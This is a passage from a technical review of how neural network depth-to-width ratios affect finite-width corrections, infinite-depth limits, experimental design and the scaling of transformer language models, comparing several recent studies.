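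Setting $a = 1$ may cause a loss of feature diversity. *Sliding Networks* (2026) proposes a family of residual structures intended to preserve both feature learning and feature diversity.

### Infinite depth without a fixed ratio

Hyperparameter transfer makes most sense if large networks approach a common limit, because training then changes little as the networks grow. Recent proofs establish such limits for both branch factors.

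Yao, Wu and Gao (2025), in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, studied one-layer blocks under Depth-µP. The main difficulty is that signals and gradients depend on each other, because gradient descent uses each weight matrix to carry signals forward and its transpose to carry gradients back. Before training, the effect of this dependence on the gradients has a mean square of order $1/n$ at every depth. After a training step, part of the effect remains even at infinite width, but each layer contributes only about $1/L^2$, compared with $1/L$ for the main effect of the update. Over $L$ layers these contributions add up to about $1/L$, so they disappear as depth increases.

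In the limit, a pair of stochastic differential equations describes the signals and gradients, and the network's output is no longer random. The proof takes width to infinity first and depth second, for a fixed number of training steps, each on one example. In experiments on CIFAR-10, the error after 30 epochs fell roughly as $1/L + 1/n$. This suggests the order of the limits does not matter, but the theorem does not establish this for training.

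Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, proved a joint limit for two-layer blocks, with the same dependence on depth as CompleteP. These networks have two widths: the embedding dimension $D$, which is the length of the signal that the skip connections carry, and the hidden width $M$ inside each block. After a fixed number of steps of clipped gradient descent, the distance from the limit is at most a constant times

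$$\frac{1}{L} + \sqrt{\frac{D}{LM}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}.$$

The theorem requires $M$ to grow at least as fast as $D$ and as the logarithm of $L$, but not a fixed ratio of depth to width. The output again becomes deterministic, so differences between seeds vanish in large networks. A ratio still appears in the middle term, but depth is in the denominator, so adding layers brings the network closer to its limit, rather than further from it as in a plain network.

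Chaintron and colleagues checked the bound on small tanh networks with 50 blocks. The error in the hidden signals matched it closely, but the error in the output was smaller. They conjecture that the output error is of order

$$\frac{1}{L} + \frac{D}{LM} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}.$$

These terms stay in proportion when $M$ and $D$ both grow as the square of the depth. Ignoring constants, all three terms are 1/32 for a network with 32 blocks and $D = M = 1{,}024$, and 1/64 for one with 64 blocks and $D = M = 4{,}096$. The second network has 32 times as many weights and half the value of $L/D$.

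This shape rule, with depth proportional to the square root of width, matches Yaida's at $s = 1/2$, but Yaida's rule keeps feature learning constant in a plain network, while Chaintron and colleagues' rule reduces the distance from a limit as efficiently as possible. A network closer to the limit is not necessarily more accurate for the resources it uses. The constants in the bound also grow extremely fast with the number of training steps and examples, so the theorem does not show how large a network must be for its limit to describe a full training run.

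## Comparing networks of different size at a fixed ratio

Researchers studying how size affects a neural network must choose how to enlarge it. In a plain fully connected network, changing only the width $n$ or only the depth $L$ also changes the ratio $r = L/n$, and therefore how far the network departs from the infinite-width description. Increasing both in proportion keeps $r$ fixed. The argument for scaling this way is strong for random networks, but extending it to trained networks requires further assumptions.

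### The argument

A fixed-ratio family is a set of networks of different sizes that share the same $r$. The argument for using one has four steps:

1. In a plain network at criticality, the leading departures from the infinite-width description, for a single input, depend on the network's shape through $\nu r$. Hanin proved this for ReLU, tanh and similar functions, for large widths at a fixed depth.
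2. Multiplying width and depth by the same factor leaves $\nu r$ unchanged. This is arithmetic.
3. The leading departures are therefore nearly the same throughout a fixed-ratio family. For ReLU and linear networks this follows from exact formulas that hold at any width and depth. For tanh it is an inference, because Hanin's theorem puts no limit on how fast its errors grow with depth.
4. If trained networks in the family behave differently, a change in these departures is not the reason. This is an inference for every activation function, since it applies a result about random weights to trained ones.

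Hanin calls $L/n$ the "effective network depth". Widening a network without adding layers therefore makes it effectively shallower, so it differs from the original in effective depth as well as size.

The argument rules out one explanation for a difference between small and large networks, but others remain. In ReLU networks, for example, the angle between two inputs shrinks with depth even at infinite width. Larger networks are deeper when the ratio is fixed, so different inputs look more alike by the last layer.

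### A worked example

The table starts from a ReLU network with 8 hidden layers of 100 neurons and enlarges it in different ways. The fourth cumulants come from Nica and Ortmann's formula, $3[(1+5/n)^{\ell}-1]$:

| Change | Width | Hidden layers | $r$ | Weights | Fourth cumulant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 8 | 0.08 | 80,000 | 1.43 |
| Double both | 200 | 16 | 0.08 | 640,000 | 1.45 |
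| Double both twice | 400 | 32 | 0.08 | 5,120,000 | 1.46 |
| Widen only | 400 | 8 | 0.02 | 1,280,000 | 0.31 |
| Deepen only | 100 | 32 | 0.32 | 320,000 | 11.3 |

Increasing the number of weights 64-fold at a fixed ratio raises the fourth cumulant by about 2%. The cumulant approaches 1.48 as the network grows, and the remaining gap is about $4.5/n$. Widening alone cuts the cumulant to about a fifth, and deepening alone multiplies it by about eight.

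Many experiments instead vary width and depth one at a time. *Flat oceans* (2026), for example, studies how network size affects the number of invariant parameter directions, along which the weights can change without affecting what the network does. Widening its fully connected networks from 32 to 256 neurons at fixed depth cuts $r$ by a factor of eight. In a separate set of networks with 128 neurons per hidden layer, going from 2 to 5 hidden layers raises $r$ from 0.016 to 0.039.

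Separate sweeps can still isolate the effect of size if the measured quantity follows a power law. Suppose that it grows as $n^a$ with width and as $L^b$ with depth. It is then proportional to

$$\left(Ln^2\right)^{(a+b)/3}\, r^{(2b-a)/3},$$

where $Ln^2$ is roughly the number of weights. This works poorly if the effects of width and depth do not simply multiply. In the worked example, widening multiplies the fourth cumulant by 0.22 and deepening multiplies it by 7.9. Combining the two factors predicts 2.5 for the network with 32 layers of 400 neurons, but the true value is 1.46. An experimenter who relied on the separate sweeps would wrongly conclude that size itself increases the departure from a Gaussian.

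### Counting weights and layers

In a large network nearly all the weights connect one hidden layer to the next, so

$$\text{number of weights} \approx Ln^2 = rn^3.$$

Doubling both width and depth multiplies the number of weights by eight. To double the number of weights at a fixed ratio, an experiment multiplies both width and depth by 1.26. If the training data grow in proportion to the weights, each doubling of width and depth requires about 64 times as much computation, which limits how many sizes an experiment can include.

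The approximation is worse for small networks, because the input layer can hold a large share of the weights. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so a network with 8 hidden layers of 100 neurons has about 149,000 weights, more than half of them in the first layer. Doubling both width and depth multiplies the total by 5.1 the first time and by 7.0 the second. A report of such an experiment should therefore give the actual weight counts.

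Depth also has to be a whole number, so it is simplest to choose the depth first and set the width to $L/r$. With $r = 1/64$, networks of 4, 5 and 6 layers have widths of 256, 320 and 384. Choosing the width first and rounding the depth can change $r$ by as much as an eighth in a network of 4 layers, but by less than 2% in one of 32.

In small networks, the output's fourth cumulant also depends on whether the depth includes the output layer. Suppose networks of width 100, 200 and 400 have 8, 16 and 32 layers, including the output layer. They then have 7, 15 and 31 hidden layers, and their fourth cumulants are 1.22, 1.34 and 1.41. This is a rise of 15%, compared with 2% when the number of hidden layers is proportional to width. The corrections of order $1/n$ also become noticeable in very small networks. With two hidden layers of 25 neurons, the ratio is still 0.08 but the cumulant is 1.32.

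### Designing the experiment

A fixed-ratio family measures the effect of size at one ratio. To find out whether the ratio matters too, the experimenter needs a second set of networks with different values of $r$ and the same number of weights. Each eightfold increase in $r$ then halves the width and quadruples the depth. For ReLU networks with about 640,000 weights, the choices include:

| Width | Hidden layers | $r$ | Fourth cumulant |
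|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 283 | 8 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| 200 | 16 | 0.08 | 1.45 |
| 141 | 32 | 0.23 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 64 | 0.64 | 65 |

These networks are equal in size, but their departures from a Gaussian differ by a factor of more than 400. The deepest may not train at all. Repeating the sweep at a second size shows whether the effect of size depends on the ratio. Three sizes and three ratios give nine shapes, and training each shape with ten random seeds takes 90 runs.

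Using more seeds lets the experiment detect smaller effects. If the standard deviation between runs is 10% of the average, the average of ten runs has a standard error of about 3%. Within a fixed-ratio family of plain networks, the theory predicts similar variation at every size, so each size needs about the same number of runs. Networks with a larger $r$ vary more, so they need more runs. Reporting failed runs and medians as well as averages also matters, because a few extreme networks can dominate an average.

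*Flat oceans* uses matching seeds across models for the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The shared order removes one source of random difference, but networks of different shapes cannot have identical starting weights.

Before looking at the results, the experimenter should also set rules for how much data each network gets and when to measure it. Training the whole family on the same number of examples keeps depth × samples / width fixed as well, while increasing the number of examples with the number of weights raises it. *Flat oceans* compares networks both after equal numbers of passes through the data and at matched stages of training, such as when they first reach high accuracy. The two comparisons can give different answers because some shapes take longer to reach the same accuracy.

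Equal numbers of parameters do not guarantee equal computation, particularly in transformers. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared transformers with about 400 million parameters each in *DepthBench*. Processing 4,096 tokens took about 3.0 trillion operations with 16 layers and 4.4 trillion with 70. The deeper models were narrower, so they needed fewer parameters to convert tokens to and from lists of numbers. This left 345 million parameters for their layers, compared with 284 million in the wider models. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with about 300 million parameters in the layers of every model.

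A single learning rate can suit one shape much better than another. The safest approach is to tune it for every shape, but that multiplies the compute needed. Using a scaling rule and checking it on a few networks takes less. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide for high-energy physics, tests a rule based on CompleteP at seven widths and five depths. The best learning rate was the same at every width but drifted with depth, and dividing the learning rate by the square root of depth removed most of the drift. According to the guide, the best learning rate and batch size also change with the length of training, so settings tuned for short runs can distort a comparison of long ones.

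### Matching different activations and architectures

Two networks with the same $r$ but different activation functions can depart from a Gaussian by very different amounts. Matching these departures requires equal values of $\nu r$, where $\nu$ is 5 for ReLU, 2 for linear networks and 2/3 for tanh. For example, a ReLU network with 8 layers of 800 neurons has $\nu r = 0.05$ and about 5.1 million weights. A linear network with 15 layers of 590 neurons and a tanh network with 31 layers of 409 neurons have nearly the same $\nu r$ and number of weights.

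Using the same $\nu r$ for two networks matches their departure from a Gaussian but not every effect of finite width. The average first-order change in the neural tangent kernel, which measures feature learning, is proportional to $r/3$ for ReLU networks and $r/6$ for linear networks. At equal $\nu r$, this change is therefore 25% larger in the linear network. An experiment on feature learning should match this change instead of $\nu r$.

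For other architectures and scaling rules, the ratio $L/n$ may not be the right quantity to fix. The table shows how to enlarge several kinds of network when the width becomes four times as large:

| Network | Quantity to hold fixed | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, NTK scaling | $L/n$ | Multiply by 4 |
| Plain, µP, for feature learning | $L$ | None |
| Plain, other rules in Yaida's family, for feature learning | $L/n^{1-s}$ | Multiply by $4^{1-s}$ |
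| Linear recurrent, $t$ steps | $t/\sqrt{n}$ | Multiply the steps by 2 |
| Residual, branches scaled by $1/\sqrt{L}$ | No single ratio | Any |

A plain network in Yaida's family can keep both feature learning and the variation between seeds constant as it grows only if $s = 0$. Otherwise, the experimenter has to choose which of the two to keep constant. A fair comparison of the residual networks in the last row reports the errors from width and depth separately.

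In a transformer, fixing the ratio of layers to model dimension does not determine the number of attention heads. Wang and colleagues used 16 heads in every model, so the channels per head fell from 76 in their widest model to 40 in their narrowest. The high-energy physics guide instead uses 32 channels per head and adds heads as the model widens. When a family of models grows at a fixed $r$, using the same number of heads throughout keeps the ratio of depth to channels per head fixed, while using the same number of channels per head keeps the ratio of depth to heads fixed. Both ratios cannot stay fixed, because the number of heads multiplied by the channels per head must equal the model dimension.

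### Studies that held the ratio fixed

The largest published example is *Predictable Scale*, in which Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) studied about 1,000 language models. They wanted to predict a model's loss from only its number of parameters and the amount of training data, which requires a rule that sets every other detail of the architecture from the number of parameters. They call the resulting set of models a family and treat it as the unit of comparison, so that researchers can compare how the losses of two families change with size.

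Li and colleagues first varied the ratio at a constant number of parameters and found a broad, flat optimum. They then fixed the ratio at a value within that range, without searching for the exact best one. Such settings, they write, "need not be globally optimal, but they must remain constant as N varies", where N is the number of parameters. They treat learning rates and batch sizes similarly, requiring only that these do not noticeably limit a model's performance.

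Their fitted law predicted the performance of a 25.1-billion-parameter model to within 0.47%, although this model was far larger than any used for the fit. This shows that performance can change smoothly with size at a fixed ratio, but not that fixing the ratio was necessary, because they did not fit the same law to models of varying shape. Their reason for fixing the ratio was practical and did not depend on the theory of random networks.

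Other studies have kept the ratio nearly fixed without adopting this as a rule. In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues plotted the widths and depths of models from earlier studies and from industry, and found that most lie near a single line. They warn that a law fitted to such models may not apply to others. Their own 22 models have widths from 256 to 3,072 and depths from 3 to 80 layers.

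To test how much the selection of models matters, McLeish and colleagues picked five of their models that resembled those used to fit Chinchilla, a well-known scaling law for language models. With only these five, the main exponent of their own law, which determines how fast the best model size grows with computation, fell from 0.70 to 0.63. Selecting the matching models from the Chinchilla data raised that law's exponent from 0.51 to 0.61. Both selections also left fewer training runs, so shape may not account for all of the change. Even so, a law fitted to models at one fixed ratio needs testing at a second ratio before anyone treats it as a general law of size.

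### One ratio may favour one architecture

Comparing architectures at a fixed ratio can be unfair, as Wang and colleagues' results show. They trained ten kinds of transformer at several ratios and tuned the learning rate for each kind. The table gives the validation loss (lower is better) for three of them. The standard design normalises the signal before each block. Hyper-connections carry several signals in parallel past each block, and full attention residuals let each block directly use the outputs of all earlier blocks.

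| Design | 16 layers, $r = 0.013$ | 32 layers, $r = 0.036$ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.759 | 2.782 |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 |
| Full attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 |

The advantage of full attention residuals over the standard design is 0.008 at the smaller ratio and 0.064 at the larger one, which is eight times as large. The choice of ratio can also change which version of attention residuals does better. One version uses fewer resources by combining the earlier outputs into about eight groups. It beat the full version with 20 layers, where its loss was 2.715, but did worse than the full version with 32 layers, where its loss was 2.730.

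This is a good reason not to compare architectures at only one ratio. It is a weaker objection to using a fixed ratio to study size, since the small and large networks then have the same architecture. When comparing architectures, it is better to sweep the ratio and report the difference at each value. *Depth Memory* (2026) does this for a new residual design at 400 million and 1.6 billion parameters. The design beat the standard transformer at every ratio tested and at both sizes. It also beat the other designs in almost every comparison, but hyper-connections did slightly better in the deepest 400-million-parameter model.

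### The best ratio may change with size

If the best ratio changes with network size, some networks in a fixed-ratio family will have a poor ratio. *How to scale your HEP ML models* reports such a change in transformers that classify jets, the sprays of particles that high-energy collisions produce. As the number of parameters grew from 10 million to 100 million, the best $r$ fell by a factor of about 3.2, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of parameters. Taken literally, this means that only the width should grow as parameters are added.

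Other work suggests that the best ratio settles at a constant value. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) considers a loss with separate contributions from width and depth:

$$\text{loss} = E + \frac{A_w}{n^{\beta}} + \frac{A_d}{L^{\alpha}}.$$

For a fixed number of parameters, proportional to $Ln^2$, the best ratio changes with the number of parameters $P$ as

$$r_{\text{best}} \propto P^{(\beta-\alpha)/(2\alpha+\beta)}.$$

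The best ratio is constant only when $\alpha = \beta$. If both are 1, it is $2A_d/A_w$ at every size. The result for jets corresponds to a very large $\alpha$, where extra depth stops helping once a network is deep enough. The paper's fit to trained models lets the best ratio vary with size, and the paper notes that rounding, optimisation and the amount of data can all shift the best shape in practice.

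*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) also predicts a constant best ratio for large models, and cites as support the shapes of several families of language models, including GPT-3 and the family that Li and colleagues trained. But developers chose those shapes by judgement, and Li and colleagues deliberately used a ratio that was only close to the best. The shapes are therefore weak evidence of what the best ratio is.

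A moderate drift in the best ratio does little harm. When $\alpha = \beta = 1$, using $k$ times the best ratio multiplies the part of the loss that depends on width and depth by

$$\frac{2k^{1/3} + k^{-2/3}}{3}.$$

Being wrong by a factor of two in either direction raises this part by 5% or 6%, and being too high by a factor of 3.2 raises it by 13%. So a drift as large as the one for jets could become a problem in a family that spans a wide range of sizes.

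More importantly, tuning each network to its best shape answers a different question. The high-energy physics guide fixes only the budget and tunes everything else, including size, shape and amount of data, to find which architecture achieves the lowest loss. An engineer choosing what to build needs this answer, but it may not explain why large networks behave differently from small ones, because tuning may change $r$ along with size, and either could then be the cause. Repeating the sweep of ratios at two or more sizes answers both questions. Comparing networks with equal $r$ shows the effect of size, and the lowest loss at each size shows what tuning adds.

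### Training may undo the match

Two networks can depart equally from a Gaussian before training and still learn differently. However, according to Yaida, when the expansion parameter is small, the outcome of training with a given optimiser can be expressed entirely through quantities at initialisation. Under NTK scaling that parameter is $L/n$, which gives some reason to expect networks with the same small ratio to have similar leading corrections after training too.

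This holds only for smooth activation functions and a data set that does not grow with the network. Even then, the infinite-width part of the answer can change with depth.

Under Gawade and colleagues' law for neural collapse, a deep linear network that grows at a constant ratio compresses each class at a rate that differs from its limiting value by order $r/n$. Doubling both width and depth therefore roughly halves the difference. They caution that they derived their equations for large width at a fixed depth, and that the errors could build up over many layers. The limit also assumes that a constant describing the data and the prior is the same at every depth.

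These results make it plausible that plain networks with the same small ratio stay matched through training, but an experiment should test this. It can measure, at every size in the family, how much the neural tangent kernel changes during training and how much the trained outputs vary between seeds. If both measurements are nearly the same at every size while accuracy improves with size, these finite-width effects are unlikely to explain the improvement. If either measurement changes with size, the networks were matched only at the start, and finite-width effects could still explain why they behave differently after training.

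## What experiments on network shape show

In trained transformers, shape affects performance much less than size does, and the loss changes little over a wide range of ratios. Studies disagree about whether the best ratio rises, falls or stays constant as models grow. None of them shows that finite-width corrections cause the effects of shape.

Most of these experiments measure the loss of a language model, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better. For these models, $r$ is the number of layers (each an attention block and a feed-forward block) divided by the model dimension.

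### The 2020 result that shape hardly matters

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers with the same number of parameters but different shapes in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Their parameter count, about $12Ln^2$, excluded the embedding parameters, which convert tokens to and from lists of numbers. A model with 6 layers of width 4,288 ($r = 0.0014$) reached a loss within 3% of one with 48 layers of width 1,600 ($r = 0.03$). Their deepest model of about this size had 207 layers of width 768 ($r = 0.27$). Only models with fewer than two layers or extreme ratios departed much from a single curve relating loss to the number of parameters.

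Making up a 3% difference in loss takes about 1.5 times as many parameters under Kaplan and colleagues' law. The law says that loss is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.076, so even doubling the parameters lowers loss by only 5%. Shape therefore matters little compared with a millionfold change in size, but a poor shape can still waste a third of a model's parameters.

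Later work qualified this result. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) found that the best shape depends on the data, with models of images and mathematics doing best at $r$ of about 0.2, at least ten times the best ratio for language. Dey and colleagues argue that the original comparison put deep models at a disadvantage because it used the standard parametrisation, which does not adjust the learning rate or the residual branches for depth, and trained every model on the same number of tokens.

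### The ratio in well-known language models

Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, list the shapes of several large language models, which give these ratios:

| Model | Layers | Width | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 96 | 12,288 | 0.008 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 118 | 18,432 | 0.006 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 80 | 8,192 | 0.010 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 0.008 |

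The largest model has 77 times as many parameters as the smallest, but their depth-to-width ratios differ by a factor of only 1.5. Dey and colleagues trace this to Kaplan's experiments, in which a ratio of about 0.01 worked best. Many developers then kept the width at about 100 times the depth as they scaled up.

The agreement between these models is therefore partly due to convention. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) notes that scaling width and depth in proportion is common, but that existing theory cannot show it makes the best use of computation.

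### Gemstones: the answer depends on which models are fitted

To study shape, McLeish and colleagues trained the Gemstones, 22 transformers in five groups, from 50 million to 2 billion parameters. Each of the larger groups has a wide model, a standard model and a deep model. In the billion-parameter group, the wide model has 8 layers of width 2,560, the standard model has 18 of width 1,792 and the deep model has 36 of width 1,280, so $r$ is 0.003, 0.010 and 0.028. They trained each model on 350 billion tokens and released more than 4,000 checkpoints.

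They used these checkpoints to estimate how the best number of parameters grows with computation. The exponent varied greatly with the method:

| Data used | Lowest loss at each budget | Formula fitted to all losses |
|---|---|---|
| All checkpoints | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Only the first 100 billion tokens | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Only after 120 billion tokens | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Half the learning rate | 0.51 | 0.67 |
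| Learning rate lowered to zero at the end | 0.60 | 0.70 |

When computation increases a thousandfold, the best model becomes about 24 times as large if the exponent is 0.46, and more than 120 times as large if it is 0.70. Choosing five models similar to those behind the Chinchilla law also changed the exponent. These exponents describe the best size rather than the best depth-to-width ratio, but they give good reason to distrust a law of shape based on one set of models and one method.

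With about equal computation, deeper Gemstones models had lower loss and higher accuracy on benchmark tests. When training was compared by GPU hours instead, wider models did better. McLeish and colleagues attribute the wider models' advantage to their training software, which split each layer across processors but did not assign different layers to different processors.

Dey and colleagues say this study favours shallow models, and attribute this to a learning-rate rule that was unsuitable for deep ones. The results do favour shallow models when compared by GPU hours, but not when compared at equal computation. If the rule did hold back the deep models, the study underestimates the benefit of depth.

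### CompleteP: a better parametrisation reduces the cost of depth

Dey and colleagues repeated the shape comparison with CompleteP, which divides each residual branch by the depth. They trained models with about 50 million, 300 million and 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters, using 20 tokens per parameter. The deepest models had 63, 125 and 179 layers. These shapes did best under both µP and CompleteP:

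| Non-embedding parameters | Best shape tested | $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 16 layers, width 512 | 0.031 |
| 300 million | 24 layers, width 1,024 | 0.023 |
| 1.5 billion | 32 layers, width 1,984 | 0.016 |

Dividing the branches by the square root of depth instead favoured slightly wider models.

The parametrisation had a much larger effect on the cost of a poor shape than on which shape was best. For the models with 1.5 billion parameters, the validation losses were:

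| Shape | $r$ | µP | Branches divided by $\sqrt{L}$ | CompleteP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, width 1,984 | 0.016 | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 |
| 179 layers, width 832 | 0.215 | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 |
| Increase in loss | | 0.084 | 0.091 | 0.044 |

CompleteP roughly halved the penalty for a depth-to-width ratio 13 times as large, so its saving in computation over µP grows with depth. On six benchmark tasks, the 179-layer CompleteP model and the µP model with the best shape both averaged 54.3% accuracy.

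CompleteP also widened the range of good shapes. At 1.5 billion parameters, models trained with CompleteP stayed within 1% of the best loss up to $r = 0.085$, compared with 0.026 under µP. With ten times as much training data, the deepest 300-million-parameter model still had a smaller penalty under CompleteP (0.054) than under µP (0.086). Nearly half of the apparent penalty for depth in the 1.5-billion-parameter µP models therefore came from how they were scaled and tuned.

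### The 64-layer model that did worse than a 32-layer one

Fahim and Karim argue that large language models are much too deep. They trained 30 transformers, which the abstract describes as ranging from 17 million to 7 billion parameters, although the smallest in the full results has 27.5 million. Each had the standard design. The table shows the best and the most extreme shapes at the three largest sizes:

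| Parameters | Layers | Width | $r$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 12 | 2,560 | 0.005 | 2.847 |
| 1.1 billion | 24 | 1,792 | 0.013 | 2.821 |
| 1.1 billion | 80 | 1,024 | 0.078 | 2.978 |
| 3.2 billion | 16 | 3,840 | 0.004 | 2.553 |
| 3.1 billion | 40 | 2,432 | 0.016 | 2.519 |
| 3.0 billion | 72 | 1,792 | 0.040 | 2.681 |
| 6.9 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 0.008 | 2.298 |
| 6.4 billion | 64 | 2,816 | 0.023 | 2.417 |

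At 7 billion parameters, the 64-layer model's loss was 0.12 nats, or 5%, higher than the 32-layer model's. By Kaplan's law, a 32-layer model with half as many parameters would have about the same loss as the 64-layer model.

The difference in parameter count explains little of the gap. The 64-layer model had 7% fewer parameters, which by the same law accounts for about 0.013 nats, a tenth of the gap. An appendix instead lists this model with a width of 2,896 and 7.08 billion parameters, more than the 32-layer model, but the paper's formula gives about 6.7 billion for that width. Most of the gap remains with either set of figures.

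The learning rate could explain much more of it. Every model in the main comparison used the same peak rate, $3\times10^{-4}$. Fahim and Karim tried other rates only with 16 layers, where the loss was 3.11 at $10^{-4}$, 3.05 at $3\times10^{-4}$ and 3.15 at $6\times10^{-4}$. A rate off by a factor of two or three raised the loss by 0.06 to 0.10 nats. If the shared rate suited 32 layers but not 64, that mismatch could account for most of the gap.

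Some evidence goes against this explanation. Wang and colleagues tried several learning rates for each shape of their 400-million-parameter models, and the same rate was best for every shape of the standard design. However, their 32-layer standard model ($r = 0.036$) was only 0.023 nats worse than their 16-layer one ($r = 0.013$). Such a small penalty suggests that something other than shape enlarged the gap at 7 billion parameters.

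Parametrisation is another plausible cause, since the models did not scale their branches with depth. Fahim and Karim acknowledge that methods for stabilising deep networks might allow greater depth. They also used a single random seed, so their standard errors measure how much the loss varied near the end of one run, not how much it would vary between runs.

A small ratio probably does work better with this training recipe, since the deepest models also did worst at 1 and 3 billion parameters. The size of the gap is much less certain, and the gap is not good evidence that a 64-layer model must do worse when its designers scale and tune it for its depth.

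### A law for the best depth that does not follow

Fahim and Karim explain the penalty by "gradient starvation". In their models, gradients weaken on the way back from the output, so the earliest layers of a deep network learn slowly. They define the critical depth as the number of layers over which gradients shrink by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. In measurements at widths $n$ from 256 to 1,536, the critical depth was about $2.06\,n^{0.44}$ layers.

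They also give a second formula for critical depth, $2.43\ln n$, which they fitted to losses. The two formulas disagree badly:

| Width | $2.06\,n^{0.44}$ | $2.43\ln n$ | Actual depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,432 (best model with 3 billion parameters) | 64 layers | 19 layers | 40 layers |
| 2,816 (deep model with 6.4 billion) | 68 | 19 | 64 |
| 12,288 (GPT-3) | 130 | 23 | 96 |

The claim that GPT-3 is about four times too deep is based on the logarithmic formula. The power law fits the gradient measurements much better, and under it both GPT-3 and the 64-layer model that did worse are below their critical depths. The best model with 3 billion parameters has twice as many layers as the logarithmic formula allows.

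Under the paper's law for the best shape, depth should grow as $C^{0.12}$ and width as $C^{0.34}$, where $C$ is the training compute. The ratio $r$ would then fall as $C^{-0.22}$.

The derivation does not support these exponents. It assumes that the model is below its critical depth, so the loss depends on shape only through the number of parameters, $12Ln^2$. Networks with the same $Ln^2$ then have the same loss, and no depth-to-width ratio is best. Inserting the stated constants into the derivation's final formulas also gives an exponent of 0.28 for both depth and width, which would keep $r$ constant.

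The measurements do not clearly support a falling ratio either. Between 1.1 and 3.1 billion parameters, the best $r$ rose from 0.013 to 0.016. It was lower at 7 billion, but only two shapes were tested there.

### Newer designs change the effect of depth

Studies of network shape from the second half of 2026 show that the connections between layers strongly affect the best ratio. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the standard design and its variants with different normalisation or scaling did best at ratios between 0.013 and 0.023. Networks with hyper-connections or full attention residuals kept improving as they became deeper and narrower, up to 70 layers of width 640 ($r = 0.11$).

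The pattern was the same when every model had the same number of non-embedding parameters. At 1.6 billion parameters, models with full attention residuals still benefited from depth, but models with hyper-connections no longer clearly did. Training with hyper-connections had also become less stable, and one 500-million-parameter run failed.

*Depth Memory* reports that its own residual design did best at moderate ratios at 400 million parameters. At 1.6 billion, the design improved steadily with depth over the tested range, from $r = 0.014$ to 0.036.

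*Loopback Transformer* (2026) compares the standard transformer with looped ones, which pass the signal through the same layers more than once. The standard design did best with 24 layers. With 64 layers, its loss was higher by 0.076 at 374 million parameters and by 0.035 at 778 million, so the gap roughly halved as the model roughly doubled in size. The best depth tested for the Loopback design rose from 24 layers to 48.

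According to Wang and colleagues, recent large models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 use designs related to hyper-connections and attention residuals. The ratios of GPT-3 and Llama 3 may therefore be a poor guide to the best shape for newer models.

### Does the best ratio change with size?

*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* covers the most detailed set of shapes, with 152 shapes at 12 sizes from 0.3 million to 50 million parameters. The best depth grew as $P^{0.46}$ and the best width as $P^{0.27}$, where $P$ is the number of parameters, so the best depth-to-width ratio grew as $P^{0.19}$. This ratio was about 0.04 at 1 million parameters (5 layers of width 128) and 0.12 at 50 million (40 layers of width 332).

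Other studies found the opposite trend or none:

| Study | Parameters | Change in the best $r$ with size |
|---|---|---|
| *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* | 0.3 to 50 million | Rises as $P^{0.19}$ |
| *Depth Memory*, new design | 400 million and 1.6 billion | Rises |
| *Neural Scaling Universality* | Chinchilla models | Constant at 0.016, by assumption |
| Dey and colleagues | 50 million to 1.5 billion | Falls, roughly as $P^{-0.19}$ |
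| Fahim and Karim, stated law | 27 million to 7 billion | Falls as $P^{-0.28}$ |
| *Loopback Transformer*, standard design | 374 and 778 million | Falls by about 30% |
| High-energy physics guide | 10 to 100 million | Falls, roughly as $P^{-0.5}$ |

The ratio in the entry for *Neural Scaling Universality* is constant because the fit assumes the same exponent for width and depth. In the Loopback study, the standard design did best with 24 layers at both sizes, so only its width grew. McLeish and colleagues also cite earlier theoretical and experimental work in which the best depth of large models grows only as the logarithm of width, which implies that the ratio falls as models get wider.

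The trends are less certain than their exponents suggest. Near the optimum, the ratios that Dey and colleagues tested were spaced about a factor of two or more apart, so the best ratio could lie between about 0.016 and 0.073 at 50 million parameters, and between 0.007 and 0.035 at 1.5 billion. A constant ratio of 0.02 fits their results at all three sizes.

Differences in training can also outweigh the effect of size. At 50 million parameters, the best ratio was 0.12 in one study and 0.031 in the other. The models with the larger ratio took individual bytes as input, had attention heads with only four channels, and used a feed-forward width that varied with shape. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* also did not tune training separately for each depth and warns against treating its result as a rule for large models.

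The best ratio is hard to locate because the loss changes little near it. At 30 million parameters, every model with 16 to 64 layers came within 0.5% of the best loss, although $r$ ranged from 0.04 to 0.31. Small differences between runs can easily move the apparent optimum by a factor of two.

*Neural Scaling Universality* estimates that in larger language models, any depth-to-width ratio from 0.006 to 0.05 raises the reducible loss (the part that a better model could remove) by less than 5%. GPT-3, PaLM, Llama 3 and Mistral all have ratios in this range.

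Current evidence therefore does not establish whether the best ratio changes with size. Keeping the ratio fixed does little harm over a tenfold range of sizes, but the uncertainty matters more over a thousandfold range. By the end of that range, a fixed $r$ would be almost four times too large if the best $r$ falls as $P^{-0.19}$, or almost four times too small if it rises at the same rate.

### Shape affects loss, but finite-width corrections may not be the cause

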